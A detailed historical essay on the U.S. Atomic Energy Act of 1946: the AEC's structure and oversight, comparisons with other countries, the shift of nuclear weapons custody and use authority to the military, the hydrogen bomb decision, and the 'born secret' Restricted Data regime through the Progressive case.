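Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the president appointed the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission with the Senate's consent. The first five would serve until August 1948, and their successors would serve staggered five-year terms. The president could remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1935 the Supreme Court had ruled that the same words in another statute barred a president from dismissing a commissioner over policy. A general manager, also appointed by the president, carried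 out the commission's decisions. The commission's four divisions handled research, production, engineering and military application.

The Act specifies that the scientific advisers should come "from civilian life" but contains no similar requirement for the commissioners. Its drafters could rely on an older law, under which an Army officer on the active list forfeited his commission by accepting a civil office. Truman presumably had this rule, which dated from 1870, in mind when he wrote of principles in American statutes "since 1870". In section 2(d) Congress set the rule aside for only one post, the director of military application, who had to be a member of the armed forces.

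An officer who left the service could therefore join the commission. Lewis Strauss, one of the first five members, had been a rear admiral in the naval reserve. The chairman, David Lilienthal, had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. Robert Bacher was the only scientist. The other two members were Sumner Pike, a former securities regulator, and William Waymack, who had chaired an economic policy committee.

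Two outside bodies advised the commission:

- The General Advisory Committee had nine members, whom the president appointed for six-year terms. They met at least four times a year and gave advice on scientific and technical questions. The commission didn't have to take it, and neither did the president. In October 1949 the committee, with Oppenheimer as chairman, advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead three months later.
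- The Military Liaison Committee consisted of representatives whom the Secretaries of War and the Navy chose. The commission had to consult it on whatever the committee itself judged to concern military applications, including the manufacture and storage of bombs. The armed services, for their part, had to keep the commission informed of their own atomic work. If the committee thought that the commission was harming the services' responsibilities, it could complain to the two secretaries. If either agreed, he could take the matter to the president, whose decision was final.

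The military committee could not veto the commission's decisions, but with one secretary's support it could make the president settle a dispute. A commission that expected him to side with the committee had good reason to compromise first.

The ownership provisions went further than anything in American peacetime law. The commission owned all fissile material in the country, including any produced later, and every plant that could produce it, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Uranium ore could remain in private hands, but once it had been mined, nobody could transfer more than trivial quantities without a licence. Inventors could not patent anything useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons. The commission could lend fissile material for research or medical treatment, as long as no borrower received enough for a bomb.

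The commission could hire contractors to operate its government-owned plants, and it did, much as the Army had. A company could also, in principle, obtain a licence to use atomic energy itself, after a report to Congress and a ninety-day wait. But no licence could cover an activity that produced new fissile material. Because an ordinary uranium reactor makes plutonium, this ruled out private nuclear power stations until Congress changed the law in 1954.

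In section 1(a), the U.S. Congress declared that nobody could yet determine the effects of civilian atomic energy and that any law on it would be "subject to revision from time to time". *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments*, an official compilation by the U.S. Congress, lists five amending laws between July 1948 and October 1951, starting with one that extended the terms of the sitting commissioners.

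The AEC lasted until 1975, but the United States has kept the act's central idea that a civilian agency should design and make its nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous part of the civilian Department of Energy, now does this work. The Nuclear Weapons Council, which Congress created in 1986 to coordinate the departments of Defense and Energy, succeeded the Military Liaison Committee.

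### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Secrecy made it hard for Congress to supervise the new commission, so the Act created a Joint Committee of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from the same party in either group. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee could call witnesses, subpoena documents and hire its own experts. It did this on behalf of the other 513 members of Congress, most of whom would never see the secret material.

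American joint committees usually study a subject and issue reports. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could also send legislation to the floor of both houses, and every bill mainly about atomic energy had to pass through it. House and Senate committees normally prepare separate versions of a bill, which provides some check on each, but on atomic energy the same eighteen people did the work for both houses. An agency therefore had little to fear from the rest of Congress if it satisfied the committee, and no other committee to turn to if it did not.

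Over time the committee's members came to know the subject well and to care about it a great deal, which made them less detached. McMahon, for instance, pressed Truman hard to build the hydrogen bomb. By the 1970s critics were complaining that the committee promoted nuclear power when it was supposed to be supervising its safety. In January 1977 the House took away the committee's power over House bills. Congress abolished the committee later that year and left atomic energy to several ordinary committees.

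The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) examines the 9/11 Commission's recommendation that Congress consider a joint committee on intelligence modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Congress kept its separate House and Senate intelligence committees, but it had already borrowed some of the atomic committee's wording. Since 1980 the law has required American intelligence agencies to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed".

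### The same technology in other countries

Four other countries with atomic programmes set up their first peacetime institutions within fifteen months of Hiroshima. If the technology had determined the American arrangement, these countries should have arrived at something similar.

| Country | Founding text | Days after Hiroshima | Who directed the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Decree of 20 August 1945 | 14 | A Special Committee under Lavrenty Beria, head of the secret police |
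| France | Ordinance of 18 October 1945 | 73 | A scientist and an administrator, under the head of government |
| United States | Act of 1 August 1946 | 360 | Five full-time commissioners |
| Canada | Act of 31 August 1946 | 390 | A control board for regulation; the National Research Council for the laboratories |
| Britain | Act of 6 November 1946 | 457 | The Minister of Supply |

In the decree Stalin signed, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) put nine men in charge of everything from uranium mines to the bomb. Only two of them, Igor Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were scientists. A technical council of eleven members, most of them scientists, examined research plans but had no power of its own. A new directorate ran the laboratories and factories, and no outside organisation could interfere with it or ask it for information without special permission. Beria also took charge of atomic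 espionage. Kapitsa quarrelled with him and was off the committee by the end of the year.

Read literally, the Soviet atomic programme was close to being under civilian control. Beria was a marshal and several colleagues were generals, but they ran the police and the war industries, and the regular army did not direct the programme. Few American supporters of civilian control would have recognised this as what they wanted. They assumed there would be courts, a free press and a legislature that could ask questions, and without those it makes little difference whether a soldier is in charge. The Special Committee ended in 1953 after Beria's arrest, and a new ministry took over its work.

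France chose a state body with unusual freedom, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA). According to the preamble to its founding ordinance, *Ordonnance instituant un Commissariat français à l'énergie atomique* (Journal officiel de la République française, 1945), the CEA had to be very close to the government because the country's fate might depend on its work, but it also needed freedom of action to be effective. The head of government therefore chaired its governing committee. A scientist, the high commissioner, directed the research, and an administrator-general controlled the money. The CEA kept its accounts like a business, as the state-owned Renault factories did. Its remit covered science, industry and national defence, and the president of a committee coordinating defence research sat on the governing committee.

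The French text also went through very fast. According to CEA's *Pioniere von gestern Wegbereiter von morgen*, a bilingual exhibition booklet, de Gaulle received it on 14 October and his government approved it on the 18th, three days before France elected a new assembly. (Some copies carry the date 30 October.) Coutrot (1981), in *La création du Commissariat à l'énergie atomique*, describes a handful of scientists and officials who designed the institution in strict secrecy, free of parliament and pressure groups, and then managed it. She contrasts their speed with the slow compromises of ordinary democratic politics and judges the result durable. The institution was not free of conflict, since the government dismissed the first high commissioner, the Communist physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in 1950. But officials were still amending the 1945 ordinance seventy years later, as Bulletin officiel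 des armées' *Décret n° 2016-311* (2016) shows.

Britain's Act gave the powers to a minister instead of a commission. The Minister of Supply was a politician answerable to Parliament, and his department bought weapons for the armed forces. An Atomic Energy Authority took over the programme in 1954. Canada, which had worked on the wartime project but decided not to build bombs, set up a five-member Atomic Energy Control Board to regulate the field. Its first president was Andrew McNaughton, a retired general, whose appointment would have been very controversial in Washington.

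All five governments kept atomic energy under state ownership or close state control. They disagreed about who should direct it, and each borrowed from institutions it already had: a police apparatus, a nationalised car company, a supply ministry, a regulatory commission. They may have chosen state control because the plants were expensive and the product was dangerous, but these five cases are weak evidence for that. All five countries had just come out of a war in which the state ran much of the economy, and three of them had worked on the same bomb, so they might have nationalised a less dangerous invention too.

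## Who held the weapons and who could order their use

A law can put civilians in charge of an atomic programme without settling who keeps the finished bombs, who can order their use, or who decides which bombs to build. Section 6 of the 1946 Act covered possession and building but not use. Even so, civilian authority over use has outlasted civilian possession of the bombs.

### Custody

Under section 6 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission made and kept the bombs, but the president could order it to deliver them to the armed services "for such use as he deems necessary" to defend the country. Congress set no limit on the number and required no vote, so the president alone could transfer the whole stockpile to the military.

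At first there were few weapons to hand over. The fullest account is the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). In April 1947 the AEC sent Truman a report with the number of bombs left blank, and Lilienthal told him the figure aloud. There were about 13, none of them assembled, and Truman was shocked.

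The fissile material in these early bombs sat in a removable capsule. Without it, the rest of the weapon, which officials called the non-nuclear assembly, could not produce a nuclear explosion. The AEC could therefore let soldiers handle most of a bomb while it kept the capsule.

The Military Liaison Committee asked for custody of complete weapons in November 1947. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, objected that the weapons were too complicated for the services to maintain. After the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe, but the bombs stayed in the United States.

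On 21 July James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, asked Truman for the entire stockpile, according to Wellerstein's (2025) history of Truman's atomic decisions. Forrestal argued that divided control risked confusion in a surprise attack and that crews needed to know the weapon they would use. He also wanted to spread the bombs among bases, and thought that military experience would improve later designs. Lilienthal answered that the services lacked the expertise, and that in any case this was a question of principle for the president. Truman told the officers that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Kenneth Royall, by now Secretary of the Army, did not help his case by complaining that 98 per cent of the atomic budget went on weapons that nobody meant to use.

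Truman refused the request two days later. In a public statement of 24 July, he called the custody of atomic weapons a proper function of "the civil authorities" (Truman Library, 1948). But Forrestal came away believing that Truman might reconsider after the November election.

By 1950 the armed forces were already doing most of the AEC's custodial work. At one permanent storage site, eleven AEC employees supervised about 500 military personnel, who inspected and maintained the bombs. Formal transfers began that June and sped up after the Korean War started.

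| Date | What the president approved for the armed forces | What the AEC kept |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June 1950 | 90 non-nuclear assemblies for training | Every capsule and the war reserve |
| Summer 1950 | Non-nuclear parts for Britain, Guam and an aircraft carrier | Every capsule |
| 6 April 1951 | A small number of complete weapons, for Guam | Nearly every capsule |
| 20 June 1953 | Capsules to match the parts on ships and at overseas bases under sole American control | The rest of the stockpile |
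| 29 August 1955 | Dispersed weapons of up to 600 kilotons | Larger weapons, wherever they were, and the reserve |
| 26 February 1959 | All dispersed weapons | A general reserve |

The transfer of April 1951 was the first to include nuclear components. Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, learned of the request by chance and telephoned the White House, but Truman had decided before they met. In September 1952 Truman approved a general rule, which Lay (1952) circulated to the departments in *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons*. The Pentagon would hold all weapons overseas, and as many at home as it needed for "operational flexibility and military readiness". Generals could interpret that phrase broadly. In December 1954 the Pentagon planned to raise the share of nuclear components at its bases and overseas from 19 per cent to about 40 per cent within seven months.

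Under the 600-kiloton rule of 1955, Eisenhower wanted the AEC to keep custody of weapons of that size, about forty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, even on military bases. The AEC posted small teams of custodians there, and at first they had to travel with the capsules. The Pentagon complained that a civilian aboard a warship, even with a good cover story, would reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. In June 1956 the AEC agreed that military officers could act as its custodians on ships and in transit. From February 1957 officers did so everywhere the weapons were dispersed, although the weapons formally remained in civilian custody.

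A practice alert in June 1955 had exposed serious delays in the plan for handing the remaining weapons to the military in an emergency. Eisenhower responded in April 1956 by making the transfer automatic. If one of several senior commanders declared a defence emergency, every finished weapon would pass to the military without further approval from the president. A revised agreement in 1960 left the transfer order to the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone above them.

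The Pentagon history puts the stockpile at 12,305 weapons in mid-1959, but censors have removed the figures for how many the AEC and the military each held. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, estimates that the AEC held all but a few dozen of roughly 1,000 weapons when Eisenhower took office in 1953, and that the military held 90 per cent of some 18,000 when he left in 1961. A summary of an AEC paper, attached to the *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy* of May 1961, also puts the AEC's share at less than 10 per cent. That could still have been well over a thousand weapons, more than the entire stockpile of 1953. The AEC gave up the last of its reserve in 1967.

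Civilian custody ended without any president announcing it. Wellerstein attributes its end to many small decisions and gives three causes: the growing fear of surprise attack, later commissioners who fought less hard than Lilienthal, and new weapons with the fissile material sealed inside. He is wary of the last cause because designers could have kept the capsules removable if anyone had insisted. The timing supports his caution, since Truman was transferring complete weapons in 1951, years before sealed designs became common. The fear of war was probably more important.

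Custody became harder to define once the United States began storing weapons for its NATO allies. By early 1960 some allied squadrons had two aircraft on fifteen-minute alert, and commanders wanted American weapons loaded in advance. The Pentagon held that it kept custody as long as unauthorized people could get at a weapon only by force. Representative Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy accepted this for an armed aircraft on the ground with an American guard beside it, but not for one in the air. Senator Clinton Anderson thought custody was shared as soon as the bomb was on the aircraft. For the Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, American possession of the warhead at the moment of launch depended on a government agreement and an American officer with a key.

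### The authority to order use

Presidential control over the use of atomic bombs began with the decision to stop the atomic bombing of Japan in August 1945. The order to bomb Hiroshima, issued on 25 July by General Thomas Handy, the acting Army chief of staff, allowed additional bombs to be dropped "as soon as made ready" without requiring the president's approval (OSTI, *Handy to Spaatz*). On 10 August Groves reported that another bomb would be ready for the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. General George Marshall, the chief of staff, wrote on the memorandum that it was not to be released over Japan "without express authority from the President", according to the Marshall Foundation's *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President* (2023). Truman told his cabinet the same day that the atomic bombing would stop, according to *Groves to Marshall on third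 atomic bomb (with reply)*, in the online document collection The President and the Bomb.

For almost three years nobody turned it into a general rule. In May 1948 Royall asked the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy, who would give the order to use atomic weapons in the next war. He suggested it might be the Joint Chiefs, the president or "some other agent of the government".

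The US National Security Council adopted the conclusions of NSC-30, *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, on 16 September 1948. NSC-30 required the military to plan for atomic war but left the decision to use the bomb to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required". The council declined to say in advance whether or when he should use it. Its staff feared that any public debate would raise moral objections at home and might persuade Soviet leaders that the United States would hold back from using the bomb.

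NSC-30 was a secret policy paper, and Congress had no part in it, but officials began to describe the president's authority as statutory. In November 1950, Truman's remarks at a press conference left the impression that a field commander might decide to use the bomb in Korea. The White House then announced that "by law, only the President" could authorise its use. The National Security Council's *Staff Study* (1952) repeats the claim and quotes section 6 of the Act in support.

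The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* rejects that reading, because section 6 concerns who has physical access to the weapons. This seems right, since the phrase "for such use as he deems necessary" concerns when the AEC must hand bombs over, and the section doesn't specify who may order an attack with them. The better legal argument for the president's authority is that the Constitution makes him commander-in-chief. But custody did give his authority practical force at first, because no general could have used a bomb without the capsules the AEC held. As the weapons moved to military bases, orders were increasingly the only barrier to unauthorized use, until the government began fitting coded locks in the 1960s.

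President Eisenhower gave some military commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons, a practice called pre-delegation, so a civilian would not necessarily have made the decision. He began in the mid-1950s with the air defence of American territory, where bombers might arrive before anyone could telephone Washington. In May 1957 he signed a broader authorisation. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified records, he had approved detailed instructions, subject to revision, by early 1959. Its *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates the final approval to late 1959. If an attack struck the United States and the president could not be reached, the heads of Strategic Air Command and of the European and Atlantic commands, among others, could respond with nuclear weapons.

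There was a serious argument for letting officers order retaliation under conditions set in advance. If only the president could order it, an enemy could hope to prevent it by killing him. Eisenhower, an elected civilian, set the conditions himself, but he could not foresee the circumstances. An officer would have had to judge whether the conditions applied, perhaps with bad information and only a few minutes to decide. The public knew nothing for certain until the documents were released in 1998. Civilian authority survived in the sense that a president had chosen to delegate it, but this was much weaker than the control the White House had described to reporters in 1950.

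Congress has not settled the matter by statute since. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have introduced bills to limit first use since 2016, including a 2023 version (Council for a Livable World). The latest would bar federal money for a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike (Congress Docket, *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, 2025). The president could still retaliate alone after a confirmed nuclear attack on the United States or its allies. Markey also drafted the limit as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Markey, *Restriction on First-Use Nuclear Strikes*, 2025). Congress has enacted none of these proposals. The latest Senate bill and its House companion went to committee in January 2025, had gone no further by mid-2026, and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

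A 1952 staff study assumed that, if time allowed, Congress would declare war before the president used atomic weapons. It also expected him to hear from the Joint Chiefs, the Secretaries of State and Defense, and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, though neither expectation was binding.

### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The Act explicitly allowed the AEC to make bombs only with the president's "express consent and direction", which he had to give at least once a year. The demand for weapons came from the armed forces. At hearings in 1956 and 1957, General James Gavin said the Army needed 151,000 nuclear weapons, including 106,000 for the battlefield. The whole American stockpile in 1957 was under 6,000.

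The largest decision of this kind, whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, took 155 days, from the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949 to Truman's announcement on 31 January 1950. Truman made the Soviet test public on 23 September, and within two weeks Strauss was urging his fellow commissioners to answer it with a hydrogen bomb. Such a weapon would use a fission bomb to make hydrogen nuclei fuse and would have no obvious upper limit on its power, but nobody yet had a design that worked.

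The General Advisory Committee met at the end of October 1949 with eight of its nine members present. All eight advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They doubted that the bomb was feasible, and making tritium for it would use reactor capacity that could produce plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. They also objected on moral grounds. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States never to build it and warned that it could become a weapon of genocide. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it evil in any light and proposed asking other countries to join in a pledge not to develop it.

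The commissioners then split three to two against going ahead, with Strauss and Dean in the minority. Truman passed the question to a committee of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Louis Johnson, who had succeeded Forrestal. The Joint Chiefs and McMahon wanted the work to proceed. On 31 January the committee took its recommendation to Truman in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes, and Lilienthal explained his misgivings.

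In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) announced that he had told the AEC "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. The wording made the decision sound routine. He had also ordered a wider review of strategy, which produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950) that April. *NSC 68* quotes the advice that such a review should give due weight to "moral, psychological, and political questions", but the decision that raised those questions had already been made. Officials later rejected a proposal to forgo the first test, which took place in November 1952.

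Few people took part in the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. The eight advisers, the five commissioners, Acheson, Louis Johnson and Truman make sixteen. The Joint Chiefs, the Joint Committee, a few lobbying scientists and the staff who wrote the papers bring the total to several dozen. Congress never voted on whether to build the bomb. The public first heard of the debate in November, when Senator Edwin Johnson, who had sponsored the May-Johnson bill, accidentally revealed it on television.

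None of the sixteen was a serving officer, so civilian control had worked as intended by the standard of 1946. Civilian control gave the scientists no veto, and the armed services got the weapon their chiefs had asked for.

### What civilians kept

In July 1948 Truman said that research, development and custody of atomic weapons belonged with the civil authorities. A civilian department still designs and makes the weapons, but the armed forces now hold nearly all the finished ones and need the president's authority to use them.

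Civilian custody probably gave way because it hindered the services every day. Every capsule in an AEC vault meant a delay that officers could measure in an exercise, and each transfer to the military looked like a modest improvement in readiness. The president's authority over use hindered the services much less in peacetime, and where it threatened to slow them down, in air defence and retaliation, Eisenhower delegated some of it. No president had much reason to give up the rest. The civilian control that remains is narrower than the kind people argued over in 1946, which involved a commission answerable to Congress. American law does not require the president to consult anyone before ordering a nuclear strike.

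## Information that is secret by law

The AEC gradually lost custody of the bombs but kept control of the information about them, which the Department of Energy controls today. The U.S. Congress established this control in section 10 of the 1946 Act, which created a category called Restricted Data. The category covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" and all data on producing fissile material or using it to generate power. Data left the category only when the AEC determined that publishing it would not harm the common defence and security.

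Ordinarily, a piece of government information becomes secret when an official decides that it belongs at a level such as Secret or Top Secret. Presidents define these levels by executive order, agencies write the handling rules, and the Espionage Act of 1917 sets the punishments, as Wellerstein explains in *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?* (2022). For Restricted Data, Congress made a single decision that covered a whole subject. A reviewer at the AEC could identify Restricted Data in a document, or release it, but could not add a new topic to the category.

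In 1947, a memorandum about the amount of plutonium in a bomb was Restricted Data by law, even if nobody had stamped it, whereas an unstamped memorandum about the range of a tank gun was unclassified. On the broadest reading of the law, a correct guess about the amount of plutonium was also Restricted Data, even if the physicist who made it had never worked for the government.

The nickname came later, and in 1967 a committee of the New York City Bar Association wrote that atomic data was "born secret", while all other defence information was "born free". *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, includes this statement and a study by Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian. Hewlett found that the AEC relied on the idea throughout its existence but almost never used the phrase "born classified".

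### From dissemination to control

The government's first step after the bombings was to publish the Smyth Report, a technical history of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, on 12 August 1945. It covered the basic physics, the organisation of the work and the methods of making fissile material. It was deliberately vague about the bomb and left out implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core. More than 103,000 copies had sold by the end of 1946, according to Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, and Soviet scientists read it avidly in translation. The report also had a security purpose because, as Wellerstein (2012) points out in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, it showed the project's scientists how much they could safely say.

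McMahon's bill of December 1945 continued in this spirit. Its section titled "Dissemination of Information" separated basic science from "related technical information". Basic science included results but not the techniques for achieving them, so a physicist could presumably have reported that a plant had enriched uranium to a certain level, but not how the plant had done it. The AEC could have restricted the techniques under the Espionage Act.

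Secretary of War Patterson told the senators that the Espionage Act was too weak to protect atomic information. It didn't clearly cover spoken disclosures unless prosecutors could show subversive intent, and it didn't cover military information that private individuals had discovered themselves. The Army also doubted that anyone could separate the science from the technology in practice.

Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with documents that exposed a spy ring in Canada, including a British physicist on the Canadian atomic project. The Canadian government kept the matter quiet until February 1946, when the news reached the American press. Wellerstein attributes the leak to Groves and describes the ring as minor. The leak probably hastened the rewriting of the bill more than it caused it, since, according to Hewlett, the senators had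 from the start worried more about "the secret" than about scientific freedom.

In April the committee changed the section's title to "Control of Information", dropped the distinction between science and technique, and wrote the definition of Restricted Data. A chronology on the history blog Restricted Data (2013) calls the provision "draconian". Yet the same senators wrote in their report that other nations "can and will discover" these secrets. The House was even more restrictive. Some members wanted to require a unanimous AEC vote before anything was released, and a motion to send the bill back to committee failed by only nine votes.

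The penalties depended on what the person who disclosed the data had in mind:

- With intent to injure the United States, the maximum was death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it, and otherwise twenty years and $20,000.
- With intent to secure an advantage for a foreign nation, it was twenty years and $20,000.
- With reason to believe that someone would use the data for either purpose, it was ten years and $10,000.

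Congress removed the death penalty from these provisions in 1969, and no one had been executed under them. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were executed in 1953 for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, had been tried under the Espionage Act.

### Whether Congress meant it

The drafters clearly meant the category to be automatic. According to Wellerstein, they wanted broad secrecy but did not trust the AEC to decide how broad, so they defined the category very widely and gave the AEC power only to narrow it. McMahon explained that the AEC could reduce but not enlarge "the scope of the crime".

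It is much less clear that Congress meant to cover a private citizen's own ideas. Hewlett calls the definition the "seed" of the born-classified concept and stresses that it recognised existing practice, since the Army had already classified everything in the field. In July 1947 the Attorney General, Tom Clark, advised the AEC that there was "considerable indication" Congress had meant to include work outside the government, but he also suggested an amendment to say so explicitly. The AEC passed his letter to the Joint Committee, which did nothing. In 1965 Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Justice Department, argued that Congress would have mentioned such a drastic step if it had intended one.

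Harris (2021), in *How nuclear information has been hidden*, quotes a cautious sentence from Wellerstein's book on the subject, that the statute "was open to the interpretation" that weapons information is born secret wherever it comes from. This seems about right. After Patterson complained to the committee about privately discovered information, it adopted the words "all data" with no exception for such information, which is decent evidence that a few senators understood the wording could cover it. Most members probably never considered this, because in 1946 nearly all the work in the field belonged to the government.

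### The break with Britain

Few members of Congress knew that the United States had promised to share atomic information with Britain. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would exchange information and that neither would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. In their Hyde Park note of September 1944, they agreed that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it. The American copy of the note was misfiled among naval papers for years, apparently because someone thought the code name "tube alloys" referred to ship's equipment. In November 1945, Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a further promise of cooperation.

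The Act made these promises almost worthless. Section 10 barred any exchange on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Read literally, the criminal clauses also barred sharing weapon designs, since an official who gave one to an ally in order to help it would be securing an advantage for a foreign nation. Section 8 let international agreements override the Act, but only if they were made after it and approved by the Senate or by Congress. The wartime agreements met neither condition.

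McMahon reportedly told Churchill in 1952 that he would have written a different law if he had seen the Quebec Agreement. That may have been polite exaggeration. Truman had already refused in April 1946 to help Britain build an atomic plant, and Groves had wanted the United States to keep what it knew from "all other nations". According to Shapin's review of Wellerstein's book, Groves took that to include Britain. Congress did not intend the break with Britain, but some officials in the executive branch were content with it.

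In January 1947 a small group of British ministers under Clement Attlee decided to build a bomb independently. A year later Britain gave up its veto over American use of the bomb in return for a limited exchange of information. Talks on a closer partnership were under way when the British police arrested Klaus Fuchs in February 1950, and his arrest ended them. Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given the Soviet Union detailed information on the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, before the Act could prevent it. Britain also already knew much of the information that the Act withheld from it.

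Congress loosened the rule in stages. A 1951 amendment let the president share some data on refining, reactors and the production of fissile material if the National Security Council recommended it in writing, according to Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. The 1954 Act added limited information on the military use of weapons. Neither change covered weapon design. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952, six years after Truman signed the original Act, and a successful hydrogen bomb in November 1957. In July 1958 Congress allowed the exchange of design information with allies that had already made substantial progress, a condition that only Britain met. The two governments signed an agreement that month that restored Britain's access to American designs and is still in force.

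### What changed in 1954

The 1954 Act kept the basic definition and added weapon "design" to it, but made release easier. Previously, the AEC could declassify data only if publication would not "adversely affect" defence and security. It now had to release data that it could publish without "undue risk", so officials could accept some danger in exchange for a benefit. They also had to keep the whole category under continuous review.

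Companies interested in reactors got access through permits, which let them see Restricted Data on civil uses of atomic energy if they followed the AEC's security rules. Quist notes that Congress did not expressly provide for these permits, so the AEC created them by regulation in April 1955.

Military officers needed information such as how to store and use nuclear weapons, but access to Restricted Data required a special clearance. The 1954 Act let the AEC and the Defense Department jointly move information about military use into another category, which officials later named Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information is still secret. Officers can see it with an ordinary military clearance, but the government cannot give it to another country without a formal agreement.

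### Discoveries outside the government

The first hard case involved nine physicists who had no connection with the bomb project. In the autumn of 1945 they held seminars at the University of Pennsylvania on how the bomb might work, using the Smyth Report and published physics. They then wrote a book to show that secrecy was futile, including a chapter that described implosion. Their publisher consulted outside critics, who warned that some sections were probably secret, and the physicists sent the manuscript to the War Department.

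Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, saw that if reviewers named the lines they objected to, they would confirm which guesses were correct. He advised the government to say nothing about work done outside the project. Groves insisted on cutting the section on implosion, and the authors agreed. When the AEC took over in 1947, it wanted every copy of the original manuscript back, but the publisher had apparently lost the list of the 30 or 40 recipients. The book appeared in late 1948, without the section and largely out of date. According to Wellerstein, the government declassified implosion only in 1951, so that prosecutors could use it as evidence against the Rosenbergs.

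A private inventor was in a harder position than an author. Section 11 of the 1946 Act required anyone who invented something useful for making fissile material or atomic weapons to report it to the AEC within sixty days, unless a patent application already described it. Quist thinks an inventor without a clearance might not be allowed to possess his own discovery. Energy Department witnesses told Congress in 1980 that possession alone was not a crime. Their reading fits the text better, because the penalties cover disclosure, and acquiring or tampering with data with bad intent.

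Secrecy in private research became a practical problem in 1960, when American companies asked to develop the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it at high speed. A centrifuge plant could be small and easy to hide. The AEC staff spent more than five years drafting a regulation for "Private Restricted Data", while the Justice Department questioned its legal basis and the New York lawyers called it an unconstitutional restriction of speech. In January 1969 the commissioners sent the question out for another legal study, and the regulation never took effect. The AEC relied on persuasion and contracts instead. At its request, four companies gave up centrifuge research in the 1960s. It also offered unpaid contracts to firms whose work on laser fusion might help weapon designers, and firms that signed agreed to follow the secrecy rules.

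The government had also persuaded the press to withhold information. In March 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. For three decades the government did not have to test whether it could compel a private person to comply.

### *United States v. The Progressive*

In 1979, *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on the principle of the hydrogen bomb. Morland, a journalist with little scientific training, had worked out the principle from public sources and conversations with government scientists. The government went to court and argued that the information was Restricted Data even if it was Morland's original work. Goodale (1979) noted in *‘Born Classified’* that on this theory the government didn't have to show that anyone had classified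 or leaked the information.

Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He found that the statute was neither vague nor too broad, and thought most judges would put the right to go on living ahead of freedom of the press. To win, however, the government had to confirm that the article was accurate, which its experts were normally forbidden to do. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, stated under oath that it "describes correctly, in general, the basic principles" of the weapon.

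On 16 September a small newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed an 18-page letter by Chuck Hansen, an amateur researcher, containing much the same information. The government dropped its case, and the appeals court never ruled. Wellerstein thinks the appeals judges were leaning towards finding the born-secret idea unconstitutional. The magazine published the article and had to pay about $250,000 in legal costs.

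The legal question was whether a description of a weapon is closely enough connected to the harm it might cause to justify blocking its publication. Mary Cheh, a law professor whose article the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted, argued that explaining how to do something is different from causing it. She relied on a test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which a Supreme Court justice required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". This was hard to prove for Morland's article, because nobody can build a hydrogen bomb without first having a fission bomb and the industry needed to make it. The government was worried about countries that already had both, and a correct outline might have saved them some time. But the harm would not have been immediate, and it would have been hard to trace to a magazine.

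The Energy Department nevertheless told Congress in 1980 that the Act had worked well. Representative Paul McCloskey asked the department's lawyer, Eric Fygi, whether the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law itself. Fygi answered that this "may very well be true in this case".

### What secrecy bought and what it cost

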